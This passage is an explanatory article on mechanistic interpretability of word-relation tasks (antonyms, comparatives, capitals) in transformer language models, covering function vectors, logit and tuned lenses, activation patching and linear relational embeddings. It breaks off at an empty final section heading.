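# Antonyms, comparatives and attribute lookups as tests of how language models retrieve word relations

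## The tasks, and how a transformer's parts are tested

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a competent model puts most of that probability on "small". Only the two example pairs indicate that the task is to give the opposite. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same.

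Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such behaviour by a model's internal parts. Someone working on the prompt above wants to know which parts pick up "opposite of" from the examples, which parts get from "big" to "small", and whether those same parts also serve other tasks. The field has no settled name for tasks that give a cue word and ask for a different word in a fixed relation to it; "contrastive task" will do as a label. Antonyms, comparative adjectives and attribute lookups all fit one layout:

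| Relation | Prompt | Answer | Likely wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | hot: cold, tall: short, big: | small | big, large, short |
| Comparative | hot: hotter, tall: taller, big: | bigger | big, large, taller |
| Attribute lookup | France: Paris, Egypt: Cairo, Japan: | Tokyo | Japan, Cairo, Kyoto |

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 40 tasks of this general kind in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, including antonyms, synonyms, the capitals and currencies of countries, and the companies that sell particular products. Their standard prompt has ten example pairs, with "Q:" before each cue and "A:" before each answer. They include no comparative task. The closest tasks are past tenses and plurals, which also change a word's form.

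### Why these tasks

The answer is not in the prompt. Todd and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, in contrast to extractive tasks, where the model only has to find the right item in a list or sentence. A model that could only copy would answer the antonym prompt with "cold", "short" or "big". When a model answers "small", some part of the network must have supplied a word that is not in the prompt, and researchers can look for that part.

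The wrong answers are also informative. "Large" and "small" both fit almost any sentence that "big" fits, so a mechanism that only fetched words similar to "big" would not favor either one. To choose "small", the model has to use the antonym relation. Because the right answer is usually one token, a researcher can run the model once and read the score for "small" instead of judging a paragraph of generated text.

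These tasks are probably most useful because the relation can change while the cue word stays the same. "Big" should lead to "small" after antonym pairs, to "bigger" after comparative pairs and to "large" after synonym pairs. "Japan" should lead to "Tokyo" after country-capital pairs and to "yen" after country-currency pairs. Since the cue is the same in both runs, any difference inside the model at the last position has to come from the examples.

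Antonymy is symmetric, since "hot" leads to "cold" and "cold" leads to "hot". This rules out the idea that a model produces antonyms by adding one fixed vector to the cue's vector. Comparison has a direction, so going from "tall" to "taller" is a different task from going back. Most comparatives are the cue plus "-er", so a model could get many of them right from spelling alone. Irregular pairs such as "good" and "better" help test whether it does. An attribute lookup requires a fact that the model learned in training, because the word "Japan" does not itself indicate that the capital is "Tokyo". Some lookups also cannot be reversed. A product has one maker, for example, but a company sells many products, so the maker does not determine the product.

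### Traps in the word lists

Many words have more than one opposite. "Loud" has "soft" and "quiet", but if a test's answer list includes only "quiet", "soft" is counted as an error. Todd and colleagues' source data paired "simple" with both "difficult" and "complex". They had GPT-4 choose between such answers, gave it ten examples, and checked its choice by hand. This leaves one answer per cue, but the discarded answer may still be correct. The problem gets worse when researchers intervene on a model's parts, because a part that moves probability from "quiet" to "soft" will look harmful even though the model still gives an opposite.

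Tokenization also complicates scoring, because models often split less common words into several tokens, and a score for one token then covers only part of the answer. For antonyms, Todd and colleagues avoided this by keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens. This left 2,398 pairs and tilted the list towards common words. Where an answer in their other tasks has several tokens, they score only the first, so a model gets credit for any continuation that starts with the same token, even if it would have finished the answer incorrectly.

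The two adjectives in an antonym pair are also not interchangeable. People who hear that someone is "not tall" tend to conclude that he is short, but they are less ready to conclude from "not short" that he is tall. This asymmetry should be stronger when the negative word contains an explicit negation, such as the "un-" in "unlucky". In *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, Hénot-Mortier (2024) tested language models for the asymmetry using 107 pairs of English adjectives, 48 of which contain such a negation. She compared the probabilities that several models assigned to sentences such as "He is not tall. She too is short" and "He is not short. She too is tall". GPT-2, BERT and XLNet showed the human pattern, but RoBERTa did not.

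When Hénot-Mortier broke the sentences down word by word, she found that GPT-2's contrast came from the first adjective, before there was anything to infer. GPT-2 gave negative adjectives lower probability, and they are rarer than their positive counterparts by a wide statistical margin. GPT-2 and RoBERTa also seldom received the negative prefix as a separate unit, because their shared tokenizer split it from the rest of the word in only 21% of the adjectives that have one. For BERT and XLNet the figure was 60%. When she plotted the models' internal vectors in two dimensions, the bare adjectives of both polarities formed one cluster and the negated ones another, whereas a model that treated "not" as a reversal should have put "not tall" near "short".

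These are old models, and completing a list of pairs is a different test from negated sentences, so the result does not carry over directly, but the same confound affects antonym lists. Some cases in a list go from a common word to a rarer one and others go the other way, so a part of the model that merely favours common adjectives will seem to produce opposites in half of them. Running every pair in both directions is a simple way to expose this.

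Todd and colleagues report most of their results only for cues that the model already answers correctly after ten examples, with good reason, since a failed answer gives no mechanism to explain. "60% accuracy" after an intervention therefore means 60% of the cues the model could already answer, not 60% of all antonyms. The filter matters little in this case. When they repeated the tests without it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the results dropped only slightly on a few tasks.

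### A running sum at every position

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Finally, an output layer multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

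What makes the inside of the stack tractable is that each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output vector, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, a unit that brings in information from other positions. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, 448 in total. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

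The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel. It computes nothing itself, and the parts of the model affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. Whatever a part adds stays there unless a later part subtracts it. Each head works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate slices without interfering.

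In the antonym prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, a colon. The stream at that position starts as the vector for a colon and contains nothing about size or opposites. So if it later singles out "small", either heads brought that information from "big" and the example pairs, or MLPs computed it from what the heads brought. Since the final vector is a sum, the researcher can also split the final score into shares, one for each head and MLP. The split is only approximate because of layer normalization, which rescales the vector before the output layer.

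### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head does two separable things. For a position $i$, it decides how much weight to put on each earlier position $j$ (and on $i$ itself), and then it adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at those positions. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

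The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur only as a product, which alone determines which positions the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK circuit. $W_O$ and $W_V$ also occur only as a product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head outputs when it attends to a given position.

Suppose a head at the final colon puts 0.8 of its attention on "big". It then adds 0.8 times $W_O W_V x_{\text{big}}$ to the stream, plus a little from other tokens. The head copies if that vector raises the logit of "big", and does what the antonym task requires if it raises the logit of "small". Multiplying the OV circuit by the model's input matrix on one side and its output matrix on the other gives a table of these effects for the whole vocabulary, with one row and one column per token, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Copying shows up on the diagonal, where each token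 raises its own logit. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLPs copied to a significant degree, though they add that their summary statistic is evidence of copying, not proof.

Their toy models also show a limit that matters for contrastive tasks. A head that looks back at "keep" to help with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" will also help with "keep in bay", because what it writes depends only on the word it looks at. Similarly, a head that looks at "big" cannot write "small" in one prompt and "bigger" in another if the vector at "big" is the same both times. A one-layer model cannot get around this, but a deeper model can. Earlier layers can change the vector at "big" based on the preceding examples, the examples can affect whether the head looks at "big" at all, or an MLP at the last position can combine the cue with some signal for the relation.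 The equations allow all three, so finding out which ones occur requires experiments on trained models.

### Induction heads

Abstractive tasks are interesting because the best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is a kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text. If token A appeared earlier and was followed by B, then at the next A the head attends to B and raises B's score. In small models, two heads do this together. One records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head, in a later layer, uses those records to find a position whose preceding token matches the current one. This rule gives the wrong answer on the antonym prompt, because the current token is a colon and the earlier colons were followed by "cold" and "short". Olsson and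 colleagues suggest a looser version, in which the head finds an earlier cue that only resembles the current one and promotes a token similar to the one that followed it. They saw heads behave this way on translation. Their wider claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, rests on experiments that remove heads in small models and mainly on correlations in large ones.

### Reading a vector as words

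The output layer normally receives the last vector in the stream. Nothing stops a researcher from giving it an earlier one. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. It amounts to pretending that every layer after $\ell$ adds nothing. On the antonym prompt, one applies it to the stream at the final colon after each layer and sees at what depth "small" comes out on top. It also works on the output of a single head. A head whose output reads as "opposite" presumably has to do with recognising the task, while one whose output reads as "small" has to do with the answer.

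The lens is imprecise, and more so on some models than others. It works reasonably well on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no sensible predictions for a sample text before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For two other open models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the top word in more than half of the layers was often just the input token, which on the antonym prompt would be a colon. The lens also systematically favours some words over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits. So if the lens doesn't find "small" in the middle layers, the reason may be the lens rather than the model.

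Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, $\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, where the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicts that output much better than the logit lens does. But the correction could rely on information in $h_\ell$ that correlates with the final answer even though the model itself ignores it. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream on which the tuned lens depends most and erased them from the running model. These directions tended to be unusually important to the model's output as well.

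Most of the evidence about contrastive tasks depends on distinguishing information that is present in a model from information the model uses. If the lens shows "small" at layer 15, the information is present there, but later parts of the model may not use it. "Large" might be readable in the same vector, left over from the cue, without affecting the answer. To show that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. If damaging a head ruins the answer, the model needs that head, but the damage alone doesn't show whether the head supplies "small" or only helps to locate the cue. Most of the convincing studies read a part's output and then intervene on it.

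### Removing a part

The simplest interference is ablation, which removes a part's output to see what stops working. Zero ablation sets $a_{\ell j}$ to zero, but zero isn't inherently neutral, because the rest of the network may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled.

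The choice of prompts for the average can change the result of a mean ablation. Averaging a head's output over many antonym prompts blurs the individual cues but keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including any signal for "opposite". A head that only carries this task signal would therefore look useless when ablated. The same head would look important if the average came from a mixture of tasks, because that average blurs the task signal too.

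### Swapping a part between two prompts

Activation patching is more precise. Instead of deleting a value, the researcher replaces it with the value that the same part had on another prompt. To study how the relation gets into the answer, one could proceed like this:

1. Take "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" as the clean prompt and "hot: hotter, tall: taller, big:" as the corrupted one. If every word is one token, the positions line up.
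2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one head's output at the final colon with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits of "small" and "bigger" with what they were before, and repeat for the next head.

In an invented example, the model scores "small" 4 points above "bigger" on the clean prompt and 3 points below it on the corrupted one. If patching the head moves the difference from −3 to −1, it restores 2 of the 7 points, so the head carries a good part of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

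Patching can only reveal parts whose signal differs between the two prompts. If the cue changes but the relation stays the same, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, old:", the same procedure finds the parts that handle the particular word. It misses the parts that signal "opposite", because that signal is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", where patching will not reveal the parts that establish that the answer is a country. Two studies of antonyms that use different corrupted prompts can therefore report different heads without contradicting each other.

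The direction of the swap also matters. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run and shows which parts are enough to restore the answer, while noising puts corrupted values into the clean run and shows which parts the answer needs. The two give different results when parts depend on each other. For example, suppose the corrupted prompt changes both the relation and the cue word, as in "hot: hotter, tall: taller, old:", where the right answer is "older". Restoring only the signal for "opposite" should push the model towards "young" and barely change the score for "small", the clean answer. Because "small" depends on both the relation and the cue, denoising either one alone barely raises its score, while noising either one breaks the answer.

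Redundant parts produce the opposite failure. In some tasks, when researchers knock out an important head, a backup head that normally does little compensates for much of the loss. Noising then makes the important head look dispensable. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. They also describe heads that consistently make the correct answer less likely, so the model does better without them. Such heads make it hard to say how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. Someone who finds half of the helpful heads and misses all of the harmful ones may appear to have explained everything, and Heimersheim and Nanda know of no good solution to this problem.

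Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, because heads add to logits more or less directly. Probabilities are less reliable, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse for exploring, because it registers only the part that changes which answer comes out on top. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damages the model shrinks the differences between its logits, so if "bigger" had the higher logit, the gap closes even though nothing has promoted "small". Looking at the two logits separately guards against this error.

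Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt could change which parts seemed to matter. They recommend swapping in comparable words rather than adding random noise to the input, and they have tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states it never enters on ordinary text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, takes a similar approach. Its default is noising with a contrasting pair, and it keeps zero ablation for cases where no such pair exists, with a warning that zeros are outside the normal range by construction.

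### Shuffled labels

For tasks taught by example, a corrupted prompt can be made without a second relation by shuffling which answer goes with which cue, as in "hot: short, tall: young, old: cold, big:". This preserves the format and vocabulary, but the pairs no longer share a meaningful relation.

Todd and colleagues use such prompts to rank every attention head in a model. They first average each head's output over 100 intact ten-example prompts for a task, which gives a vector $\bar a_{\ell j}$. Then they run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, put that average in place of the head's actual output, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ goes up:

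$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. This is denoising with an averaged source. The average comes from many prompts with different cues, so it contains little about "big" in particular, and a head that scores well must be passing on something about the task. Adding up the averages of the best-scoring heads gives a "function vector", which can trigger the task in a prompt that has no examples. One limitation is that the score is a difference in probabilities, so the same contribution from a head counts for more on prompts where the answer was already close to being the model's top prediction.

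A shuffled prompt is also an imperfect baseline, because the scrambled answers evidently still reveal a good deal about what sort of word to produce. Across six tasks, including antonyms and capitals, GPT-J answered correctly 39.1% of the time with shuffled labels, against 5.5% when it saw the cue with no examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%. The method therefore finds the parts that convey information from the correct pairings, but it may miss parts that convey information available from the answers alone. The amount of such information surely varies by relation, though the six-task average doesn't show this. For example, a shuffled list of capitals still contains only capitals, which leaves one sensible answer for "Japan", whereas a shuffled list of adjectives leaves both "large" and "small" possible.

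## Word relations as fixed shifts and as linear maps

Before transformers, language systems gave each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that the difference between two words' vectors is roughly the same for many pairs in the same relation, so simple arithmetic can answer some analogy questions. For example, the vector for "Warsaw" minus "Poland" plus "China" should be close to the vector for "Beijing". On this view, a relation is one vector $v$, and adding it to a word's vector $w$ gives approximately the related word's vector, $w' \approx w + v$.

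Fixed shifts capture some relations much better than others. Later tests found that they capture inflections (plurals, verb endings) better than derivations such as "happy" to "happiness", and facts about the world better than relations of meaning such as synonyms and antonyms. They also tend to fail on relations that are not one-to-one, such as the relation between a country and its official languages.

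### Shifts inside a transformer

A transformer's vectors change with context and pass through many nonlinear layers, so it wasn't obvious that word relations would act as fixed shifts in one. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that something similar happens. They gave GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 24 layers, a one-example prompt asking for the capital of Poland and applied the logit lens at the last position. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and the output of layer 19's MLP changed it to "Warsaw".

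They then checked whether this MLP output was specific to Poland. They built prompts from a repeating string of unrelated words, such as "table mug free China", which lead the model to predict "China" next but contain no hint of capitals. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector saved from a single prompt about Poland, the model predicted "Beijing".

Over the whole test set, adding the vector made the correct capital the top word for 21.3% of countries. Similar vectors put the right answer first for 53.5% of words in the capitalisation task and 7.8% of verbs in the past-tense task. These figures are low, but the capitals vector did improve the average rank of the correct answer from about 10th to about 3rd. It had no real effect for about 37% of countries, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Subtracting the capitalisation vector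 made the first letter lowercase, as one would expect of a shift.

Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs from the top of several models. In BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of them reduced accuracy on a colour-naming task by 17% when the prompt contained the answer in the right form. When the model had to capitalise the answer itself, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%. So the MLPs seem to matter most when the model must produce a word that is not already in the prompt. The evidence for the shift itself is narrower. In GPT-J, the saved vectors worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. Across nine tasks, the mechanism appeared only in one-to-one relations.

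### Why one shift cannot produce antonyms

Antonym lists can be one-to-one too, but their symmetry rules out a fixed shift, as Todd and colleagues prove in two lines. Suppose that adding $v$ to any word gives its opposite, in both directions:

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

Then $v$ is zero and $w$ equals $w'$, which contradicts the assumption that the two words differ.

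No fixed shift $v$ can take $w$ to $w'$ and also $w'$ to $w$, even though in practice a shift only has to land closer to the target than to any other word. Let $d = w' - w$. For $w + v$ to be closer to $w'$ than to $w$, we need $v \cdot d > \tfrac{1}{2}|d|^2$. For $w' + v$ to be closer to $w$ than to $w'$, we would also need $v \cdot d < -\tfrac{1}{2}|d|^2$, which contradicts the first condition.

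Longer cycles have the same problem. Moving forward one day seven times returns to the same weekday, so the shift would have to satisfy $7v = 0$. Yet when Todd and colleagues added their function vector for "next item" to GPT-J, the model gave "Monday" after "Sunday", "January" after "December" and "a" after "z". A function vector is also a fixed vector, so later parts of the model must do something other than addition, which would also explain why the vector loses its effect when added in late layers.

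The proof applies only if the test runs in both directions. If a list always goes from the positive word to the negative one ("tall" to "short", "happy" to "sad"), the same shift never has to map "short" back to "tall", and a single vector pointing from positive to negative might do quite well. Todd and colleagues do not report how many of their antonym pairs also occur in reverse.

The proof also assumes that the cue and the answer are encoded the same way, which is true of the older word vectors. In a transformer, the middle-layer vector at "hot" differs from the final vector that makes the model output "hot". If the later encoding reversed the direction that separates "hot" from "cold", the same nonzero shift from the middle layer to the last could take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot". The reversal would then come from the change of encoding rather than the shift.

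### A worked example

Let hot = (1, 1) and cold = (1, −1). The first coordinate stands for the topic, temperature, and the second for which end of the scale the word is on. Going from "hot" to "cold" takes the shift (0, −2), and going back takes (0, 2). These cancel, so anyone who estimates the antonym shift by averaging over a list that runs both ways gets (0, 0). A matrix does better:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

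Applying $M$ twice gives back the original word. $M$ can turn each word of a pair into the other because the change a matrix makes depends on the vector it multiplies, whereas a shift makes the same change to every vector. If tall = (2, 1) and short = (2, −1), $M$ swaps them too. It multiplies the second coordinate by −1, which is an eigenvalue of $M$, the factor by which it scales one direction. Negative eigenvalues also appear in the antonym heads of trained models.

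Comparatives don't need any of this. Add a third coordinate for degree, which is 0 for the plain adjective and 1 for the comparative:

| Word | Topic | End of scale | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hotter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| colder | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The shift (0, 0, 1) now turns every adjective into its comparative, including "tall" and "short". This creates no contradiction because comparatives such as "hotter" are never cues in a comparative task, so the same shift never has to turn them back into adjectives like "hot".

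### Antonym pairs in real embeddings

In the example, the same coordinate marks the end of the scale for every adjective, but real word vectors do not seem to have such a coordinate. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, reviews earlier studies and concludes that no single direction corresponds to antonymy. One of these studies proposes that opposites share most properties and differ in a few, which vary from pair to pair.

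A single matrix can reverse several directions at once, so the fact that antonym pairs differ along different directions doesn't rule one out. But the matrix can produce the wrong word when the words in one pair differ in a property that the words in another pair share. "Old" and "young" differ in age, while "boy" and "girl" differ in sex and are both young. A matrix that reverses both age and sex would turn "boy" into "woman" instead of "girl".

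Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's in pairs of antonyms and synonyms, and in shuffled pairs of the same words. The vectors came from word2vec, GloVe, BERT and two OpenAI embedding models. UMAP, which projects high-dimensional data onto a plane while keeping neighbours together where possible, arranged the differences in a curved band that Luisto calls a swirl. Real pairs were mostly separate from shuffled ones. The swirl largely vanished with other projection methods or with cosine distance, although the larger OpenAI model still produced distinct shapes under some of those methods. Luisto does not explain the swirl. Since UMAP can distort shapes, the picture alone is weak evidence about how these models represent opposites.

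Luisto's classification scores are more informative. On the raw difference vectors, a linear classifier told antonyms from synonyms with 47% to 52% accuracy, which is about chance. A small neural network reached 63% to 91%, depending on the embedding and the data split. So the differences contain information about antonymy, but a single flat boundary doesn't separate the two classes. This is roughly what we would expect from the proof. To the extent that the order within a pair is arbitrary, each difference $d$ is as likely to appear as $-d$, so the average difference is close to zero for both antonyms and synonyms.

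### Linear relational embeddings

A more general map uses both a matrix and a shift. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J and two other models. They call the map a linear relational embedding, or LRE, after an older idea of Paccanaro and Hinton.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a fairly early layer, and let $o$ be the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model gets from $s$ to $o$ through many layers of attention and MLPs, in a way that also depends on the rest of the prompt, $c$. Call this whole computation $F(s, c)$. The hypothesis is that, for a fixed relation,

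$$F(s, c) \approx \text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix, $b$ a vector and $\beta$ a single number. Hernandez and colleagues do not train $W$. They compute the Jacobian of $F$, a table of how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when each coordinate of $s$ changes slightly, and average it over eight subjects:

$$W = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}_i\left[F(s_i, c_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i} s_i\right]$$

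The method makes a linear approximation of the model's computation at each of eight subjects, then uses the average of the eight for every subject. The prompt for each of the eight includes the other seven as examples to indicate which relation to apply. If the model's computation is far from linear between subjects, the averaged approximation will be wrong for new ones.

The factor $\beta$ corrects for the average Jacobian, which understates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this understatement to layer normalization. They set $\beta$ to 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J. Leaving it at 1 lowers the average score from 0.59 to 0.43.

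That score is called faithfulness. It is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. It covers only subjects that the model already answers correctly, and only the first token of the answer. The following GPT-J results are averages over 24 random choices of the eight examples:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
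| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 93% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Product to company | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Comparatives are almost perfectly linear in this sense. Antonyms are less so, but a single linear map still reproduces the model's answer for 69% of the opposites the model gets right, out of 95 possible answers. The score for capitals is high, but it is based on only 16 countries per trial.

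No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly names many of them. They suggest there are too many names for the model to encode linearly in any one layer. The number of names can't be the whole explanation, since the product relation has only 30 possible answers and still reaches only 31%, less than half the score for antonyms.

They also tried a pure shift, $s + b$, and the LRE was more faithful in every category of relation. This is compatible with the results of Merullo and colleagues, who add their vector late in the model at the last position, where the cue is already in a form that the output layer decodes as a word. The pure shift of Hernandez and colleagues starts from an earlier layer, at the subject's position, so it has to account for the change in encoding between there and the output as well as the relation.

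The last column of the table comes from an intervention. To change "trumpet" into "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues take the final vector $o'$ for a guitarist and work backwards through the map:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the directions to which $W$ gives little weight. They add $\Delta s$ to the vector at "Miles Davis", let the model finish its computation, and count the edit as a success if the model now predicts "guitar". In one case they made GPT-J give "walked" as the past tense of "close". Faithfulness and causality have a correlation of 0.84 across relations.

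Causality is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. For currencies, it is 98%, compared with 58% for faithfulness. Causality is easier to score well on because the map only needs to get the difference between two answers roughly right for the model to produce the new answer after an edit, while faithfulness requires the map to produce the answer by itself. These figures also use the layer and the rank of the inverse that gave the best causality for each relation, so they are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

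### What the matrix and the bias each do

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped the bias and tested $Ws$ alone. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. On 14 morphological relations, which change a word's form, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness in GPT-J, compared with 95% for the full affine map. On the other relations, it reached 40%, compared with 61% for the full map.

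Xia and Kalita left out comparatives and gradable antonyms because of preprocessing problems. These are the two BATS relations closest to those linking "big" to "bigger" and "small", so the more direct evidence on adjectives is still that of Hernandez and colleagues, who reported scores of 98% for comparatives and 93% for superlatives.

Xia and Kalita also tested an additive version, which kept the bias and dropped the matrix. It failed on morphology but did well on many of the relations where the matrix alone had done badly. In Llama-7B, they compared one relation of each kind. For things and their colours, the matrix alone scored 19%, the bias alone 45% and both together 70%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and both together 68%.

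The bias plausibly moves the vector towards the right kind of answer, such as a colour, and the matrix determines which one. In two-dimensional projections, Xia and Kalita found that the matrix reshapes the cloud of subject vectors to resemble the cloud of answers, while the bias accounts for most of the distance between them. Results from Hernandez and colleagues, who tuned $\beta$, also support this reading. With $\beta$ at 0, only the bias remains, so every subject gets the same answer, but that answer still agrees with the model 17% of the time on average.

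It is a little surprising that the matrix should do so well on morphology, since in the worked example comparatives needed only a shift. But a matrix can imitate a shift. If all adjectives share some component, so that $u \cdot s = 1$ for a fixed vector $u$ and every adjective $s$, then

$$(I + v u^{T})\, s = s + v$$

and multiplying by this matrix is the same as adding $v$. So the success of $Ws$ doesn't establish that the model avoids adding a fixed vector for inflections. "Multiplicative" and "additive" describe the terms of the approximation, and the model's own mechanism may not divide up in the same way.

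First-token scoring may also make the morphological results look better than they are. When Xia and Kalita sorted the matrix's top predictions by form, plurals had 42 correct forms and no bare stems, while "-ness" nouns had 7 correct forms, 35 bare stems and 6 errors. A bare stem still counts as faithful whenever the model's own first token is the stem, as it would be if the tokenizer split a noun into the adjective and "ness". The same could happen with comparatives split into the adjective and "er". Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem in their past-tense task by removing verbs whose two forms begin with the same token.

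### Fit and mechanism

Some linear fits are good for reasons that have little to do with the model. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if there are matrices $L$ and $R$ such that $L e_1 + R e_2 = 0$ exactly when the words with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have that relation. They fitted such matrices to an extended version of BATS, using vectors from GloVe and two transformer models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was zero for inflections and derivations, about 0.33 for binary antonyms, and above 1 for parts and wholes.

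They measured the error on the same pairs they had used for fitting. This matters a great deal here because a pair of GloVe vectors contains 600 numbers, while a derivational relation has between 101 and 202 pairs. With so many more numbers than pairs, suitable matrices should exist for almost any one-to-one list, even one that matches words at random.

The word lists may also cause the larger errors. If India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English all satisfy the equation, then Britain–Hindi must satisfy it too, whatever the embedding. The three models differ greatly, yet their antonym errors all lie between 0.325 and 0.331, which suggests that the list determines most of the error. A control with randomly matched words would help settle this, but Nedumpozhimana and colleagues do not report one.

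The LREs of Hernandez and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they were computed from the model's own derivatives and tested on new subjects. Even so, an LRE can recover the true answer when the model's output follows a falsehood in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then leave a third statement unfinished. On nearly 12,000 such prompts, covering many relations, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

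For antonyms, the LRE starts from layer 8 of GPT-J's 28, so $W$ summarises about twenty layers of computation. No part of the model multiplies anything by $W$. A few heads might do most of this computation, or many heads and MLPs might each contribute a nonlinear piece, and the total could look equally linear in both cases. The fit therefore doesn't identify the parts involved, but any proposed set of parts must together behave much like one affine map on most of the antonyms that GPT-J knows.

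Each LRE also covers only one relation and comes from prompts that already make that relation clear, so it contains no information about how the example pairs determine which relation GPT-J uses.

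## How examples in the prompt become a signal for the task

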